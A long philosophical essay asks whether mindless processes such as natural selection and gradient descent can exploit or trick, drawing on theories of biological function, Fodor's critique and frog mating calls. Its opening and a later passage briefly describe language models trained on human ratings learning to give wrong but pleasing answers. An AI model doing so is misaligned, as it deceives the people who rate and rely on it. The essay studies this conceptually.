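# Whether a process without intent can exploit, outsmart or trick

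## Blind processes, intent and the question at issue

Natural selection and gradient descent, which engineers use to train neural networks, both produce well-fitted results without having minds. People still describe them, and the things they shape, with verbs that usually take a person as subject. A biologist may write that evolution exploits the frog's hearing when a male's call contains a sound that females were sensitive to before any male made it. A doctor may say that the bacteria outsmarted the drug. An engineer may say that training tricked the raters when a language model, trained on people's scores of its answers, learns to give wrong answers that please them.

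People who disagree about whether these sentences are true often agree on the facts, such as that the drug stopped working or that the raters approved of wrong answers. They disagree about whether the verb applies. The question is whether anything can exploit, trick or outsmart somebody without meaning to and, if so, whether natural selection can do it or only the frog can.

Such language is common. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, an essay on a philosopher of biology who has studied it at length, mentions the popular picture of a mother nature who chooses the best traits and discards the worst. In *Agential thinking*, Veit (2021) observes that evolutionary biologists also treat both organisms and natural selection as agents, and that many of them, including Richard Dawkins, call this mere metaphor when pressed. To judge that reply, one has to know what the two processes do.

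### Natural selection

Natural selection needs three things, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. The members of a population must differ from one another. The differences must be at least partly heritable, so that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals. And the variants must leave different numbers of offspring. In Darwin's example, wolves with especially long legs run faster, catch more prey, starve less often and leave more young, which inherit their long legs. After many generations most wolves have long legs, although no wolf tried to lengthen them.

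The bacteria become resistant to the drug in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one cell in a million carries a variant that protects it. Under the drug, each protected cell leaves two descendants per generation, while every ten unprotected cells leave only one in total. The ratio of protected to unprotected cells then grows twentyfold each generation, so after five generations there are about three protected cells for every unprotected one. The drug has stopped working, yet no cell has learned anything or changed its behavior. The variant was present before the drug arrived, and most cells without it died.

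That calculation used only present frequencies and present rates of reproduction. Natural selection is blind in this sense. It has no foresight, so a variant that reduces reproduction now becomes rarer even if it would be useful next year. It also has no model of the drug or of how the drug kills. It has no wishes, and some cells simply leave more descendants than others. Veit calls the process foresightless and "definitely intentionless".

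The name "natural selection" can obscure the absence of intent, because selecting is something people do. Breeders choose which dogs, pigeons or cattle will reproduce, and Darwin's comparison was that nature in effect does the same. In nature, hunger, disease, predators and a shortage of nesting sites determine which animals reproduce, without any preference for one animal over another.

### Gradient descent

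A neural network is a large calculation with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters or weights. *Deep learning* (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015) describes the usual way of setting them. A program feeds the network a few examples, computes its outputs and their errors, works out how the error depends on each weight, shifts the weights slightly and repeats the process with the next few examples. The paper compares the weights to knobs, of which a typical system of that time might have hundreds of millions. The gradient lists how much the error would rise or fall if each weight were increased by a tiny amount. Training shifts each weight in the direction that lowers the error. The paper also compares the error to a hilly landscape, in which the negative of the gradient gives the direction of steepest descent from the network's current position.

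When engineers train a model on human judgements, they try to improve a number that depends on the raters' scores. If raters tend to score confident answers higher, training shifts the weights towards confident-sounding answers, whether or not they are right.

Gradient descent is blind in nearly the same way as natural selection. It follows the slope of the error at the current setting, takes no account of more distant settings, and has no desire for a low error. But the gradient carries information about small changes that nobody has yet tried, whereas natural selection can act only on variants that already exist. Engineers also often train a second network to predict the raters' scores, then use its predictions in place of new ratings. This set-up contains a model of the raters, although the rule that adjusts the weights does not use that model to plan.

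*Optimisation*, an essay on an online forum, classes gradient descent on Atari games as a selective process, along with the evolution of antibiotic resistance. It contrasts these with predictive processes, such as a hacker using his predictions to find a way into a secure system. One commenter objected that gradient descent has no pool of competing candidates. Another replied that each update can be treated as a selection among all the small steps available, and that gradient descent and selection both work locally, with little or no foresight. The objector seems right about the mechanism, and the point will matter for any theory that ties function to a history of selection. It matters less for the question of intent, since neither commenter suggests that gradient descent involves a planner.

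### Intent and its neighbours

Intent is a mental state of aiming at a result. A liar, for example, intends his hearer to believe him. Philosophers use a similar word, intentionality, for something much wider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines it as the power of minds and mental states to be about things, or to represent them. Beliefs, hopes, love and hatred all have it. An intention is also such a state, distinguished by its special role in causing action. Someone who believes that a bridge is closed is in a state that is about the bridge, but he need not intend anything. So evidence that an animal or a language model represents its surroundings is not by itself evidence that it intends to trick anyone.

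Foreseeing an effect is different from intending it. A driver foresees that a long trip will wear down the tyres but does not intend to wear them down. A benefit can also arise without foresight or intent, as when a fallen tree lets in light that helps a seedling grow.

A thing's function is what it is for, not merely what it does. Veit repeats a comparison from Kim Sterelny and Paul Griffiths's introduction to the philosophy of biology. The heart pumps blood and makes a beating sound, but only the pumping is its function. The sun warms the planets but has no function. On one leading account, a trait's function is the effect for which past selection kept it, so function doesn't require a mind.

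Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, adds that a function is not the same as a goal. One can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Even when a behaviour has both a function and a goal, the two can differ. Some freshwater plankton move up and down over the day, which keeps the light around them roughly constant, and one might call that their goal. Okasha thinks selection probably favoured this behaviour for a benefit correlated with the light level, such as avoiding predators.

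Each of these is a candidate requirement for the three verbs, and whether a verb applies to a blind process depends on which of them it has. The liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum*, a parasite that Okasha discusses, needs to get from an ant into a sheep. An infected ant climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps its jaws to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to swallow it, which benefits the fluke. Changing the ant's behaviour is very plausibly a function of something in the fluke, since flukes that caused the change would have left more descendants. But there is no reason to think that the fluke foresees the sheep or means to reach it, and it is doubtful whether anything in the fluke is about the ant. The fluke literally exploits the ant if exploiting requires only benefit and function, but not if it requires intent.

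### Process and product

"Evolution exploits the frog's hearing" leaves it unclear what the exploiter would be, which was clear in the fluke example. The subject of the sentence is evolution, a process, but the animal that makes the call is a product of that process. Machine learning also has a process and a product: gradient descent adjusts the weights, and the trained model gives the answers.

Okasha holds that Darwinism requires us to give up the idea that evolution itself is directed at a goal, but that we can still say the organisms it produces behave in goal-directed ways. This distinction is central to his earlier book, *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. According to Wilson's review, Okasha argues that the language of agents is well grounded when biologists apply it to the products of selection, but often over-reaches and causes confusion when they apply it to selection itself.

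Some predatory female fireflies answer the flashes of males of another species with the flash pattern of that species' own females. When a male flies down to mate, the predator eats him. "The firefly tricks the male" differs from "natural selection tricks the male" because it describes an individual that gives a false signal at a particular moment and gains a meal when the victim responds as he would to a genuine one. Anyone who thinks that tricking requires intent may still reject the first sentence, but it is true if functional standards are enough.

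The second sentence is false even by those relaxed standards. Natural selection gave no signal that night and ate nothing. It is a change, over many generations, in what kinds of firefly there are. It also shaped the male, including his readiness to fly towards such flashes, which helps him when they come from his own species. If natural selection were tricking him, it would be tricking one of its own products for the sake of another, and it would gain nothing either way.

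The slip is often harmless. "Evolution exploits the frog's hearing" may just be a short way of saying that the males do, in which case the claim to assess is the one about the males. Trained models call for more care, because a product can have abilities that the process lacks. *Optimisation* lists the human talent for lying as a mixed case because selection favoured it, yet the person who lies may predict and plan. So the fact that gradient descent has no intent doesn't show that a model has none, and proof that a model plans its deceptions wouldn't show that gradient descent had planned anything.

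### Literal, metaphorical, misleading

Once it is clear which thing a sentence is about, the verb is literal if that thing meets the word's ordinary requirements, whatever they turn out to be. The verb is metaphorical if the thing does not meet them but the comparison is still informative. It is misleading if hearers draw false conclusions from it.

Okasha gives a good example of an informative metaphor. Worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers have laid, and a biologist may explain this by saying that they want the queen's offspring to survive instead. Okasha thinks the bee does not really want anything, because its nervous system is too simple and its behaviour too rigid. But he defends this way of speaking. Most of an organism's traits evolved because they contribute to a single end, its fitness. Describing the whole animal as an agent with a goal conveys that unity, which a list of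 each trait's functions would leave out.

The metaphor works less well for *Portia*, a genus of spiders that detour around obstacles to reach their prey and lose sight of it on the way. Experiments that Okasha reports found that the spider chooses its direction at each moment by whether there are horizontal lines in its field of view, a much simpler mechanism than the route planning it appears to do. Someone who hears that the spider has worked out a route will look for the wrong mechanism, and will presumably expect the spider to cope where the simple rule would fail.

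Whether a verb is literal depends on what it means and what it is applied to, but whether it misleads depends on what hearers conclude from it, which has to be investigated. A usage can therefore be both metaphorical and misleading, and saying "I only meant it as a metaphor" doesn't answer the charge that it misleads. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith makes that charge against talk of agents in evolutionary biology. In a passage that Veit quotes, he grants that such talk has "real heuristic power in some contexts" but warns that it tends to steer people wrong, even when they adopt it in an openly metaphorical spirit. Daniel Dennett, who defends such talk, replied that he had expected embarrassing examples of biologists misled by it and had found none in Godfrey-Smith's book. His complaint is fair, because the charge needs actual cases, and Veit wrote *Agential thinking* in part to supply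 them.

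## How selection gives traits functions without a mind

Biologists usually treat it as a plain fact that a crab's shell is for protection, even if they apologise for calling a gene selfish. If they are right, a thing can have a function that nobody intended, and a firefly could meet at least one of the conditions that "exploit" and "trick" might require.

Okasha (2022), in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, notes that protecting the crab's innards is a good answer to the question of why crabs have hard shells. This is an odd kind of explanation, because a shell protects nothing until it exists, and effects don't normally explain their own causes. A tool's effect can explain why the tool exists because its maker thought of that effect beforehand, but nobody did this for the crab's shell.

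### Wright, Millikan and Neander

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright suggested that a function is an effect of this kind. On his analysis, the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. Pumping blood is a function of the heart on this analysis, since animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, and the pumping results from their having hearts. The heart's thumping sound is an accident, since no animal has a heart because of it. The pumping that explains a living animal's heart took place in its ancestors, so the explanation does not require the future to act on the past.

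Wright's formula assigns functions to some things that have none. Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist whose gas hose springs a leak. The gas knocks him out before he can mend the hose. The leak is then still there because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because of the leak. This meets both of Wright's conditions, but nobody would say that the leak is for releasing gas.

Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory excludes the leak by requiring a history of copying. A thing has a "proper function" if it descends by copying from earlier things and exists partly because those things had a certain effect. Hearts have this kind of ancestry, unlike leaks. In Karen Neander's 1991 version, an organ's function is what organs of that type did that helped an animal's ancestors reproduce and so led selection to favour the genes for the organ. Philosophers call these selected-effects theories. In *Function,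 Natural Design, and Animal Behavior*, Allen and Bekoff adopt much the same definition for most claims about behaviour, such as the claim that antelopes stot, or bounce on stiff legs, to show a predator that they have noticed it.

Neander meant to capture what biologists now mean by "function". Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, describes Millikan's strategy as proposing a concept that will do the theoretical work, whether or not it matches the one people already have. William Harvey worked out what the heart was for in the seventeenth century, before the theory of natural selection existed. This isn't a problem for Millikan, because her concept doesn't have to match Harvey's. Neander has to say, and did say, that the biologists' concept has changed since his day.

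On either version, a thing's history determines its function, whatever it does now. A heart in fibrillation pumps nothing, but it descends from hearts that pumped, so pumping is still its function and it is malfunctioning. In Bauer's example, the male American alligator's water dance is for courtship even when no female responds. Something can even have a function it rarely fulfils, as with sperm, very few of which reach an egg. Much of the theory's appeal is that it allows for malfunction, and anyone who explains trickery by function will need that allowance, because tricks sometimes fail.

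If traits get their functions from selection, a trait has no function when it first appears. Suppose a new mutation once caused a predatory firefly to give the flash of another species. She would have eaten well by luck. Luring males would have become the flash's function only in her descendants, once selection had begun to favour the flash because it lured them. A trait can also outlast its usefulness. Okasha mentions the human craving for sugar, which helped people in past environments and no longer does. To avoid assigning functions to such traits, some theorists also require that a trait be useful now.

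### Persistence without offspring

Justin Garson's generalized selected-effects theory (2019) defines a thing's function as whatever it did in the past that contributed to its differential reproduction or its differential retention within a population. Zebras' stripes acquired the function of deterring biting flies through reproduction, because striped zebras left more young than stripeless ones. Garson adds retention to cover things like synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, which do not have offspring. A developing brain loses many of its synapses, and which ones last depends partly on what they do. A synapse that has outlasted its neighbours because of its effects thereby acquires a function. Learned behaviour also acquires functions through retention. If a dog gets fed when it whines at the kitchen door, it whines there more often, and its whining comes to have the function of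 getting food within a single lifetime, whether or not the dog thinks about it.

Hard pebbles on a beach outlast soft ones because they are hard, but their hardness isn't for anything, so retention alone can't be enough to give a trait a function. Garson tries to exclude such cases with the phrase "within a population", by which he means a group whose members affect one another's chances of lasting. Synapses qualify because they compete with one another, whereas a granite pebble would generally last just as long without the chalk beside it.

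The restriction doesn't clearly exclude pebbles in surf, since they also grind one another and the hard ones wear down the soft. Garson could answer that they interact too little to form a population, but then he would have to say how much interaction is enough. The question is serious for trained models because gradient descent involves no obvious group of rivals.

Garson also takes a trait's function to be its most immediate effect. On this view, the heart's function is to beat, and the circulation of the blood is a benefit that follows. Similarly, the function of a false flash may be to mislead males, with the meal as the benefit. Some definitions of deception depend on this distinction between function and benefit.

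### Causal roles and natural norms

In 1975, Robert Cummins offered a different account of function that leaves out history. He held that a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system that somebody wants to explain. If we want to explain how the body delivers oxygen, the heart's function is to pump blood. On this account, William Harvey could know the heart's function without knowing how it evolved, and a newly mutated organ can have a function on the day it appears.

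Cummins's account loses most of the contrast between function and accident. If a doctor wants to explain how the body can reveal a faulty valve through a stethoscope, the heart's thumping contributes to that capacity and so has a function too. Malfunction also becomes harder to describe, because a heart that pumps nothing contributes nothing, and it is not obvious what it is failing to do. The account also applies far beyond living things. The Moon's gravity contributes to the tides and its magnetic field does not, as Bauer observes, but nobody concludes that the Moon is for making tides.

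Natural selection would easily qualify as having functions in Cummins's sense, since it contributes, for instance, to a lineage's capacity to keep up with a changing climate. That contribution doesn't show that natural selection exploits or tricks anybody, just as the Moon's contribution to the tides doesn't show that the Moon has any aim. Most people who bring function into the debate about these verbs mean something closer to Millikan's notion.

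Allen and Bekoff think biology has room for both notions. They also distinguish function from design. A structure is designed, in their sense, if selection has progressively modified it to do its job better. Scratching fleas is one function of a dog's paws, but the paws are not designed for scratching unless they have some special adaptation for it. Similarly, a trait might have the function of misleading some animal without being well built for it.

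A more radical complaint is that nothing in nature literally has a function, on any theory that allows for failure. Bauer rejects this complaint but states it in its strongest form. Saying that a heart has failed means that it did not do what it ought to do, and "ought" implies a standard. People set standards for tools and for one another, but natural selection involves no standard, only some lineages continuing while others die out. William James held that survival enters the discussion only as "an hypothesis made by an onlooker about the future", and that an animal's organs would just as readily bring about its destruction if circumstances changed. On this view, biologists who say that the heart is for pumping are making a useful comparison to a pump that somebody made, but the heart itself has no function.

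Fred Dretske sharpened the complaint in a passage that Bauer quotes. Botanists say that a certain plant changes colour in order to attract pollinators, but the plant would change colour whether or not any pollinators came. That is true of the individual plant this season. But if the change had never attracted pollinators to its ancestors, this plant would presumably not be changing colour now, which is all that selected-effects theorists claim.

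James and Dretske have a point about the word "ought". A standard that no one holds seems to add nothing to the facts about which hearts pumped and which animals left young. Bauer thinks real norms can be found in nature and spends most of his dissertation looking for them, while Millikan declines the argument about concepts altogether. For "exploit", "outsmart" and "trick", the historical fact may be enough, because whether past luring explains a firefly's flash has a true answer even if "success" is only a figure of speech.

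### Traits that pay only while they are rare

A false signal works only if most signals of its kind are honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a male firefly gains one unit from mating and loses three from being eaten. If predators give a share q of the answering flashes, he gains (1 − q) − 3q on average by flying down, which is positive only while q is below one quarter. Above that, males that ignored the flashes would do better than males that responded to them, and the predators would go hungry. Biologists use the term negative frequency-dependent selection for cases like this, where a trait becomes less advantageous as it becomes more common.

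Christie and colleagues argued in 2022 that selected-effects theories fail in such cases, and Okasha's paper replies to them. Their main example is the Gouldian finch of northern Australia. Red-headed birds have more testosterone and beat black-headed birds in fights over nesting cavities, but black-headed birds raise larger broods. About a quarter of the birds are red-headed, and the mixture is stable.

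The standard model of such a contest is the Hawk–Dove game. Two birds meet over a resource worth V. An aggressive bird takes it from a peaceful one, two peaceful birds split it, and two aggressive birds fight until one is injured, which lowers the loser's payoff by C. If a share p of the birds are aggressive, an aggressive bird gets p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V on average and a peaceful one gets (1 − p)V/2. The two averages are equal when p = V/C. If C is four times V, the population settles with a quarter of its birds aggressive.

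The function of the red-headed finches' extra testosterone is presumably to defeat rivals for nesting cavities. Christie and colleagues objected that this function does not explain why a quarter of the finches have the extra testosterone, even though explaining why a trait exists was supposed to be the theory's great advantage. If the black-headed birds had raised no extra young, the red-headed ones would have replaced them entirely, and the extra testosterone would have had the same function but a different evolutionary explanation.

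Okasha grants all this but denies that it matters much. Even in the simplest cases, a trait's function only partly explains its presence, because the explanation also depends on the genes involved and the alternatives available. The theory requires that someone who knew the full evolutionary history could identify the function from it, but not that anyone could infer the history from the function. He also answers a secondary objection, that a trait which began common and declined to a stable share never acquired a function because selection was always against it. He replies that selection now maintains the trait at that share because of what it does, which is enough to give it a function. Both replies seem right, and they also apply to mimics. A false flash can have the function of luring males even though luring them only partly explains why some fireflies give it and most do not.

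Okasha himself identified a further difficulty with animals that cheat only occasionally. An animal may inherit a tendency to be aggressive in one encounter out of four, so when it attacks, it may be doing something that none of its direct ancestors did. Similarly, some water fleas of the genus *Daphnia* grow protective neck-teeth only if they detect a predator's chemicals while young, and one that grows them may come from a long line that never did. Okasha proposes looking for the favoured effect anywhere in the ancestral population, not just among direct ancestors.

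Okasha thinks the selected-effects theory fails where the population never settles. Male side-blotched lizards in parts of California come in three kinds. Orange-throated males hold large territories by aggression, blue-throated males hold smaller ones, and yellow-throated males look like females and sneak matings on other males' territories. Yellow does better than orange, orange better than blue, and blue better than yellow, so the three kinds rise and fall in turn. At any time, most of the males are using a strategy that selection is acting against. Okasha's intuition is that none of the three strategies has a function, but the theory, taken literally, implies that all three do, since each has spread at some time because of its effects.

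This is a problem for explaining trickery by function, because the yellow males look like a textbook case of trickery. If Okasha's intuition is right, their resemblance to females has no function. It seems more natural to reject the intuition, since the resemblance gets them past a rival in the same way whether yellow males are becoming more common or rarer that year. The drawback, as Okasha points out, is that in years when yellow is declining, its past success no longer explains the current number of yellow males.

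### Fodor's frog

So far the theory has relied on a distinction that Jerry Fodor thought Darwinians were not entitled to draw. In *Against Darwinism*, he considers a frog that snaps at flies. Nearly every small dark speck in the air around its pond is a fly, so a frog that snaps at specks catches the same flies as a frog that snaps at flies. Fodor asks what makes it true that selection favoured snapping for catching flies and false that selection favoured it for catching specks.

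He distinguishes selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it. There is selection *of* a trait if animals with the trait do better than animals without it. If that is true of fly-snappers, and the fly-snappers and speck-snappers are the same animals, it is true of speck-snappers too. But a true claim about selection *for* a trait can become false when the same animals are described differently. Philosophers call phrases like "selection for" intensional, with an s, which does not mean intentional. "Believes that" is also intensional, since someone can believe that the Morning Star is bright without believing that the Evening Star is, although both are Venus.

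His argument then runs as follows.

1. To explain why animals have the traits they have, biologists must be able to say what selection favoured a trait for.
2. If two traits always occur together, the difference between selection for one and selection for the other depends on what would have happened had they come apart.
3. Only two things could settle what would have happened: an agent that had one of the traits in mind, or general laws about which traits win.
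4. Natural selection is not an agent and has nothing in mind.
5. There are no general laws about which traits win.

Fodor concludes that the theory of natural selection cannot explain how traits are distributed among living things.

Talk of an agent comes from the comparison with breeding. In Fodor's example, Granny breeds zinnias for the market. The best-selling zinnias may also have the most elaborate roots, but she is selecting for price, because price is what she has in mind. If zinnias with simpler roots began to fetch more, she would breed those instead. In natural selection, there is no breeder with anything in mind. Richard Lewontin, in The New York Review of Books, blames Darwin's phrase "natural selection" for the confusion and thinks it has misled scientists as well as the public.

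Fodor rejects laws of selection because which traits win depends so heavily on circumstances. Being green helps an animal on a green background, unless the color also hides the animal from mates. Being large is not generally better than being small, and there are many creatures of both sizes.

### The replies to Fodor

Elliott Sober rejects the claim that only an agent or a law could settle which of two traits that occur together was selected for. In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008), he writes that "selection for" is a causal notion, and that there is selection for a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. Pumping blood caused animals to survive and the heart's thumping did not, so there was selection only for pumping, even if every animal with one trait also had the other.

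Sober's example is a toy, a tube of balls with perforated layers inside. When the tube is shaken, the smallest balls fall through to the bottom. If all the smallest balls are green, only green balls reach the bottom, but the toy, which has no mind, selects for smallness and not for greenness, because the holes stop balls by their size. Fodor, who retells the example with round and square marbles, concedes that there is a fact about what such a device sorts for and says that the structure of the mechanism determines it. Sober answers that there can then be mechanisms in nature that determine what is selected for, and that Fodor has given up his claim that only agents and laws can do this.

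Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, also disputes the claim that there are no laws. His example is R. A. Fisher's model of the sex ratio. Suppose a generation of 60 males and 40 females produces 240 young. Each has one father and one mother, so the males average four young and the females six. Parents who had daughters will therefore average more grandchildren than parents who had sons. This reasoning holds in any population with random mating in which sons and daughters take equal resources to rear, and we can use it to work out what would happen in populations that never existed. The result depends on circumstances, but so does the pull of gravity on the Earth, which varies with the position of every other body.

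Fisher's model is mathematical, and some philosophers hold that a law must be an empirical discovery. Sober says the argument fails either way. If mathematical models count as laws, there are laws of selection. If they do not, then something other than an agent or a law can determine what would have happened.

By then Fodor had expanded the argument into a book, *What Darwin Got Wrong*, with the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini. Ned Block and Philip Kitcher replied that the distinction is a matter of causation. Dark moths survived because they were dark, and no further mechanism has to pick out darkness as the cause. Like Sober, they reject the choice between an agent and a law. Fodor didn't think this answered him. He said it's true by definition that a telephone ringer rings when a call comes in, but we still want to know how the call makes it ring. It's reasonable to want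 that kind of explanation, and biologists can often give one. In the moths' case, birds see the pale ones against dark bark and eat them.

Harnad argues in *On Fodor on Darwinian Evolution* that "selecting for" a trait means only that the trait enhances reproductive success, and that a breeder's preference is one of many things that can cause this. Robert Richards adds that hospitals breed resistant bacteria although nobody working in them wants to.

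Daniel Dennett's reply, in a letter to the *London Review of Books*, criticised Fodor's use of by-products more than any one premise. Fodor had used spandrels, the spaces left over when an architect puts a dome on arches, as a model for traits that selection did not favour. But calling a trait a spandrel implies that selection favoured some other trait, and Fodor's argument was supposed to show that nobody could say that.

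Under this pressure it became unclear what Fodor was claiming. Sober had read him as denying that there is any fact about which of two linked traits is selected for, and the argument as stated does seem to imply this. In an update for the paperback of *What Darwin Got Wrong*, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini say they "wouldn't be caught dead holding" such views. They write that there is a fact about which trait causes fitness, and that scientists can discover it but cannot derive it from the theory of natural selection. Fodor said the same in a note on the blog Leiter Reports (2010), writing that the theory supplies no mechanism for picking out the traits of a creature that cause fitness.

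Put that way, the claim is much weaker, and selected-effects theorists can accept it. They need it to be true that hearts persisted because they pumped, not because they thumped. They don't need to derive that fact from a general theory, and they can learn it from experiments. Sober says one could, in principle, muffle a heart and see whether the animal did any worse. Geneticists do something similar when they disable one of two linked genes and then the other.

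In a passage that the blog Unspeak quotes, Fodor accepts scientists' metaphors as long as they can "in a pinch, be cashed", but complains that nobody has given "selection for" a literal reading. Sober's definition is a literal reading that does not mention a mind.

The frog is a harder case than the heart. The heart's thumping did nothing for the animals that had it, so the causal test rules it out. But the frog's prey set off its tongue by being small and dark, and fed it by being food, and neither property would have helped without the other. Causal facts alone do not obviously determine which property belongs in the description of what the snapping is for. Selected-effects theorists have disagreed about this. Millikan's approach favours something like "catching frog food", while Neander argued for "catching small, dark, moving things". Dennett has suggested that where nothing in the frog's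 past distinguishes the two, there may be no further fact about which is correct.

What a trait is for affects whether verbs like "trick" apply. Suppose somebody flicks a lead pellet past a frog and the frog swallows it. If snapping is for catching food, it has misfired, and one can say that the pellet fooled the frog. But the snapping has worked perfectly if it is for catching specks, and anything that went wrong lies elsewhere. None of the replies to Fodor settles which description is right, and if Dennett is right, there is nothing that settles it.

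### Whether natural selection has a function

The functions considered so far belong to products of selection, such as hearts, flashes and learned habits. By the same test, natural selection itself has no function. To have a selected-effects function, it would need earlier instances that differed in some heritable way, and the present instance would have to exist because of what those earlier ones did. Garson's weaker version would require a population of rival processes that natural selection had outlasted. There was no such population. Natural selection occurs wherever heritable variants reproduce at different rates, much as erosion occurs wherever there is soft rock and weather. It therefore does not have the function of making good fireflies or of tricking their prey.

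One might object that the conditions for natural selection have themselves evolved. Cells copy their DNA with enzymes that correct most errors, and the genes for those enzymes vary, so selection can act on mutation rates. In laboratory populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, strains with faulty repair and very high mutation rates sometimes take over because they are more likely to produce a useful mutation. Sexual reproduction may be a better example. A female who reproduces sexually passes on half her genes, while one who reproduced alone could pass on all of them. One long-standing explanation for why sex persists anyway is that shuffling genes helps a lineage adapt. If so, selection has favoured some ways of evolving over others, and one might say that the function of the surviving ways is to speed up adaptation.

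Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so selection usually lowers mutation rates, and the remaining errors may persist only because perfect copying would take too many resources. Whether selection favors high mutation rates in the bacteria is debatable, since the faulty repair gene may instead spread along with a useful mutation it happened to produce.

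Even if the objection is right about all its facts, only the repair enzyme, or sex, acquires a function, and those are traits of organisms. Selection has also favoured roots that grow downwards in response to gravity, but this has not given gravity a function.

The objection is stronger when applied to whole lineages. If asexual lineages tend to die out sooner, and new species inherit their way of reproducing from old ones, then there is something like a population of lineages that differ in how they evolve. Evolving with sex could then have a function in the lineages that survive. But selection among lineages did the sorting, and that process was not itself selected over alternatives. The argument can be repeated at a higher level, but wherever it stops, there will be a selection process that no earlier selection favoured.

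A blind selection process can have a function. During an infection, some of the body's B cells, which make antibodies, divide and mutate their antibody genes at a very high rate. The cells whose antibodies bind best to the invader survive and multiply, and most of the others die. This process involves variation, inheritance and differential reproduction within one animal over weeks, and no cell foresees anything. It has a function because animals that had it survived infections that killed others. Natural selection as a whole lacks a function because it has no such history, not because it is blind.

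## What exploiting requires

Selection can give a firefly's flash the function of luring males, although nobody intended it to. Whether this makes the firefly an exploiter depends on what "exploit" means, and the word has at least three senses.

The first sense of "exploit" is to make use of something. A mining company exploits a seam of coal, and a burglar exploits a window that doesn't lock. This sense doesn't require a victim, since coal can't be harmed. In the second sense, the exploiter profits from somebody else's weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of a chess player who exploits a weakness in his opponent's defence, which nobody blames him for. The third sense is to take unfair advantage of someone, which people do blame the exploiter for.

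The first two senses do not seem to require intent. *Defining Deception*, a blog post written to avoid the language of intention, describes some fish that bite at small, wriggling objects because such objects were usually good for their ancestors to eat. The fish's perception exploits that regularity, in the sense of making use of it. The anglerfish has a bit of tissue that wriggles in the same way, and it eats the fish that come to bite, so it profits from a weakness in its prey. Both descriptions are true even if no fish had a plan.

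### Taking unfair advantage

If any sense requires intent, it should be the third, because calling someone an exploiter in that sense is an accusation. Wertheimer and Zwolinski (2001), in *Exploitation*, an earlier version of the encyclopedia's entry, define exploiting others as taking unfair advantage of them. Alan Wertheimer pointed out that the victim may still benefit. A hiker lost in the desert might pay $1,000 for a bottle of water and still be much better off. On Wertheimer's view, she doesn't get a fair price, which is roughly the price in a competitive market where neither side lacks information or is under undue pressure.

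That definition does not mention the seller's state of mind, but the philosopher Benjamin Ferguson thinks a definition should. He argues that on the best accounts of fairness most transactions are unfair, and that often nobody can tell which side is gaining too much. If unfair gain were enough, most buying and selling would be exploitation, with nobody to blame. He therefore adds that the exploiter must believe, or ought to have believed, that his gains wrong the other person. The words "ought to have believed" cover people like the slave owners who thought slavery natural despite all the evidence.

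Ferguson's condition is weaker than intent, since an employer may know that his wages wrong his workers without aiming to wrong them. But it still requires a mind, because only something capable of belief can be at fault for failing to believe something. Natural selection and gradient descent don't meet the condition, and presumably anglerfish don't either.

Structural exploitation is a harder case, because there may be no guilty individual. The term covers institutions whose rules unfairly benefit one group at another's expense. When American women could not enter law or medicine, many became schoolteachers, and society got highly qualified teachers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that this may have been exploitation even if it was unintentional. Some economists in the Marxist tradition go further, defining an exploited person as someone who performs more labour than went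 into the goods she consumes. She can fit this definition even if no particular person is exploiting her and nobody has noticed.

On some serious accounts, then, even the moral sense of "exploit" does not require intent. Ordinary accusations of exploitation are usually narrower, according to the entry, and concern particular dealings, such as those between a con artist and an elderly victim. Ferguson, in *The Left and Right Share a Moral Theory of Exploitation*, reports that people across the political spectrum understand exploitation as the unjust use of power to secure unequal outcomes. This understanding does not mention intent, but it does seem to require someone who uses the power.

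### Sensory exploitation

Biologists use the term "sensory exploitation" when a signal suits a preference that existed before the signal did. Michael Ryan introduced the term in 1990 for his work on the túngara frog, a tropical American species whose males call for mates at night. He told Sridhar (2017), in *Revisiting Ryan et al. 1990*, that several other biologists had already come close to the idea.

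A male túngara frog's call starts with a whine, which lasts about 400 milliseconds and falls from roughly 900 to 400 hertz. He can add one or more chucks. *Environmental conditions limit attractiveness of a complex sexual signal* describes chucks as much shorter and higher than the whine, at about 2,300 hertz. Females strongly prefer calls with chucks. *The evolution of female mate choice for complex calls in túngara frogs* (Ron, 2008) tabulates experiments in which 3,135 of 3,662 females went to a speaker playing a whine with a chuck instead of one playing the whine alone. Chucks also attract frog-eating bats.

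To find out which came first, Ryan and his colleagues compared the túngara frog with *Engystomops coloradorum*, a relative from Ecuador whose males do not chuck. They used electrodes to measure which frequencies the frogs' ears responded to, and simulated how strongly different males' calls would stimulate those ears. In túngara females, the inner-ear organ that handles high frequencies responded best to sounds a little deeper than the average chuck, which would explain why they prefer the deep chucks of large males. The organ had much the same tuning in *E. coloradorum*, where it could hardly have evolved in response to chucks.

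Ryan and Stanley Rand then tested the preference itself by playing *E. coloradorum* females their own species' call with and without three túngara chucks added to the end. The females preferred the version with chucks. If both species had inherited this preference from a common ancestor, it was older than the chuck, and the first males to chuck were exploiting it.

Santiago Ron repeated the experiment with one chuck instead of three and got a different result. He put each female in a dark chamber midway between two speakers, which took turns playing the same male's call, one with the chuck and one without. Only 11 of 20 *E. coloradorum* females chose the call with the chuck. So did 5 of 19 *E. randi* females and 6 of 19 females of an unnamed species, two species whose males don't chuck. When Ron tested females with their own species' call and white noise, nearly all chose the call, so the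 set-up could detect a preference.

Ron suspects that three chucks were too many, because they nearly double the energy of an *E. coloradorum* call and frogs tend to prefer more energetic calls. Even if that preference is also older than the chuck, the first males to chuck presumably did not begin with three, and one chuck made no detectable difference.

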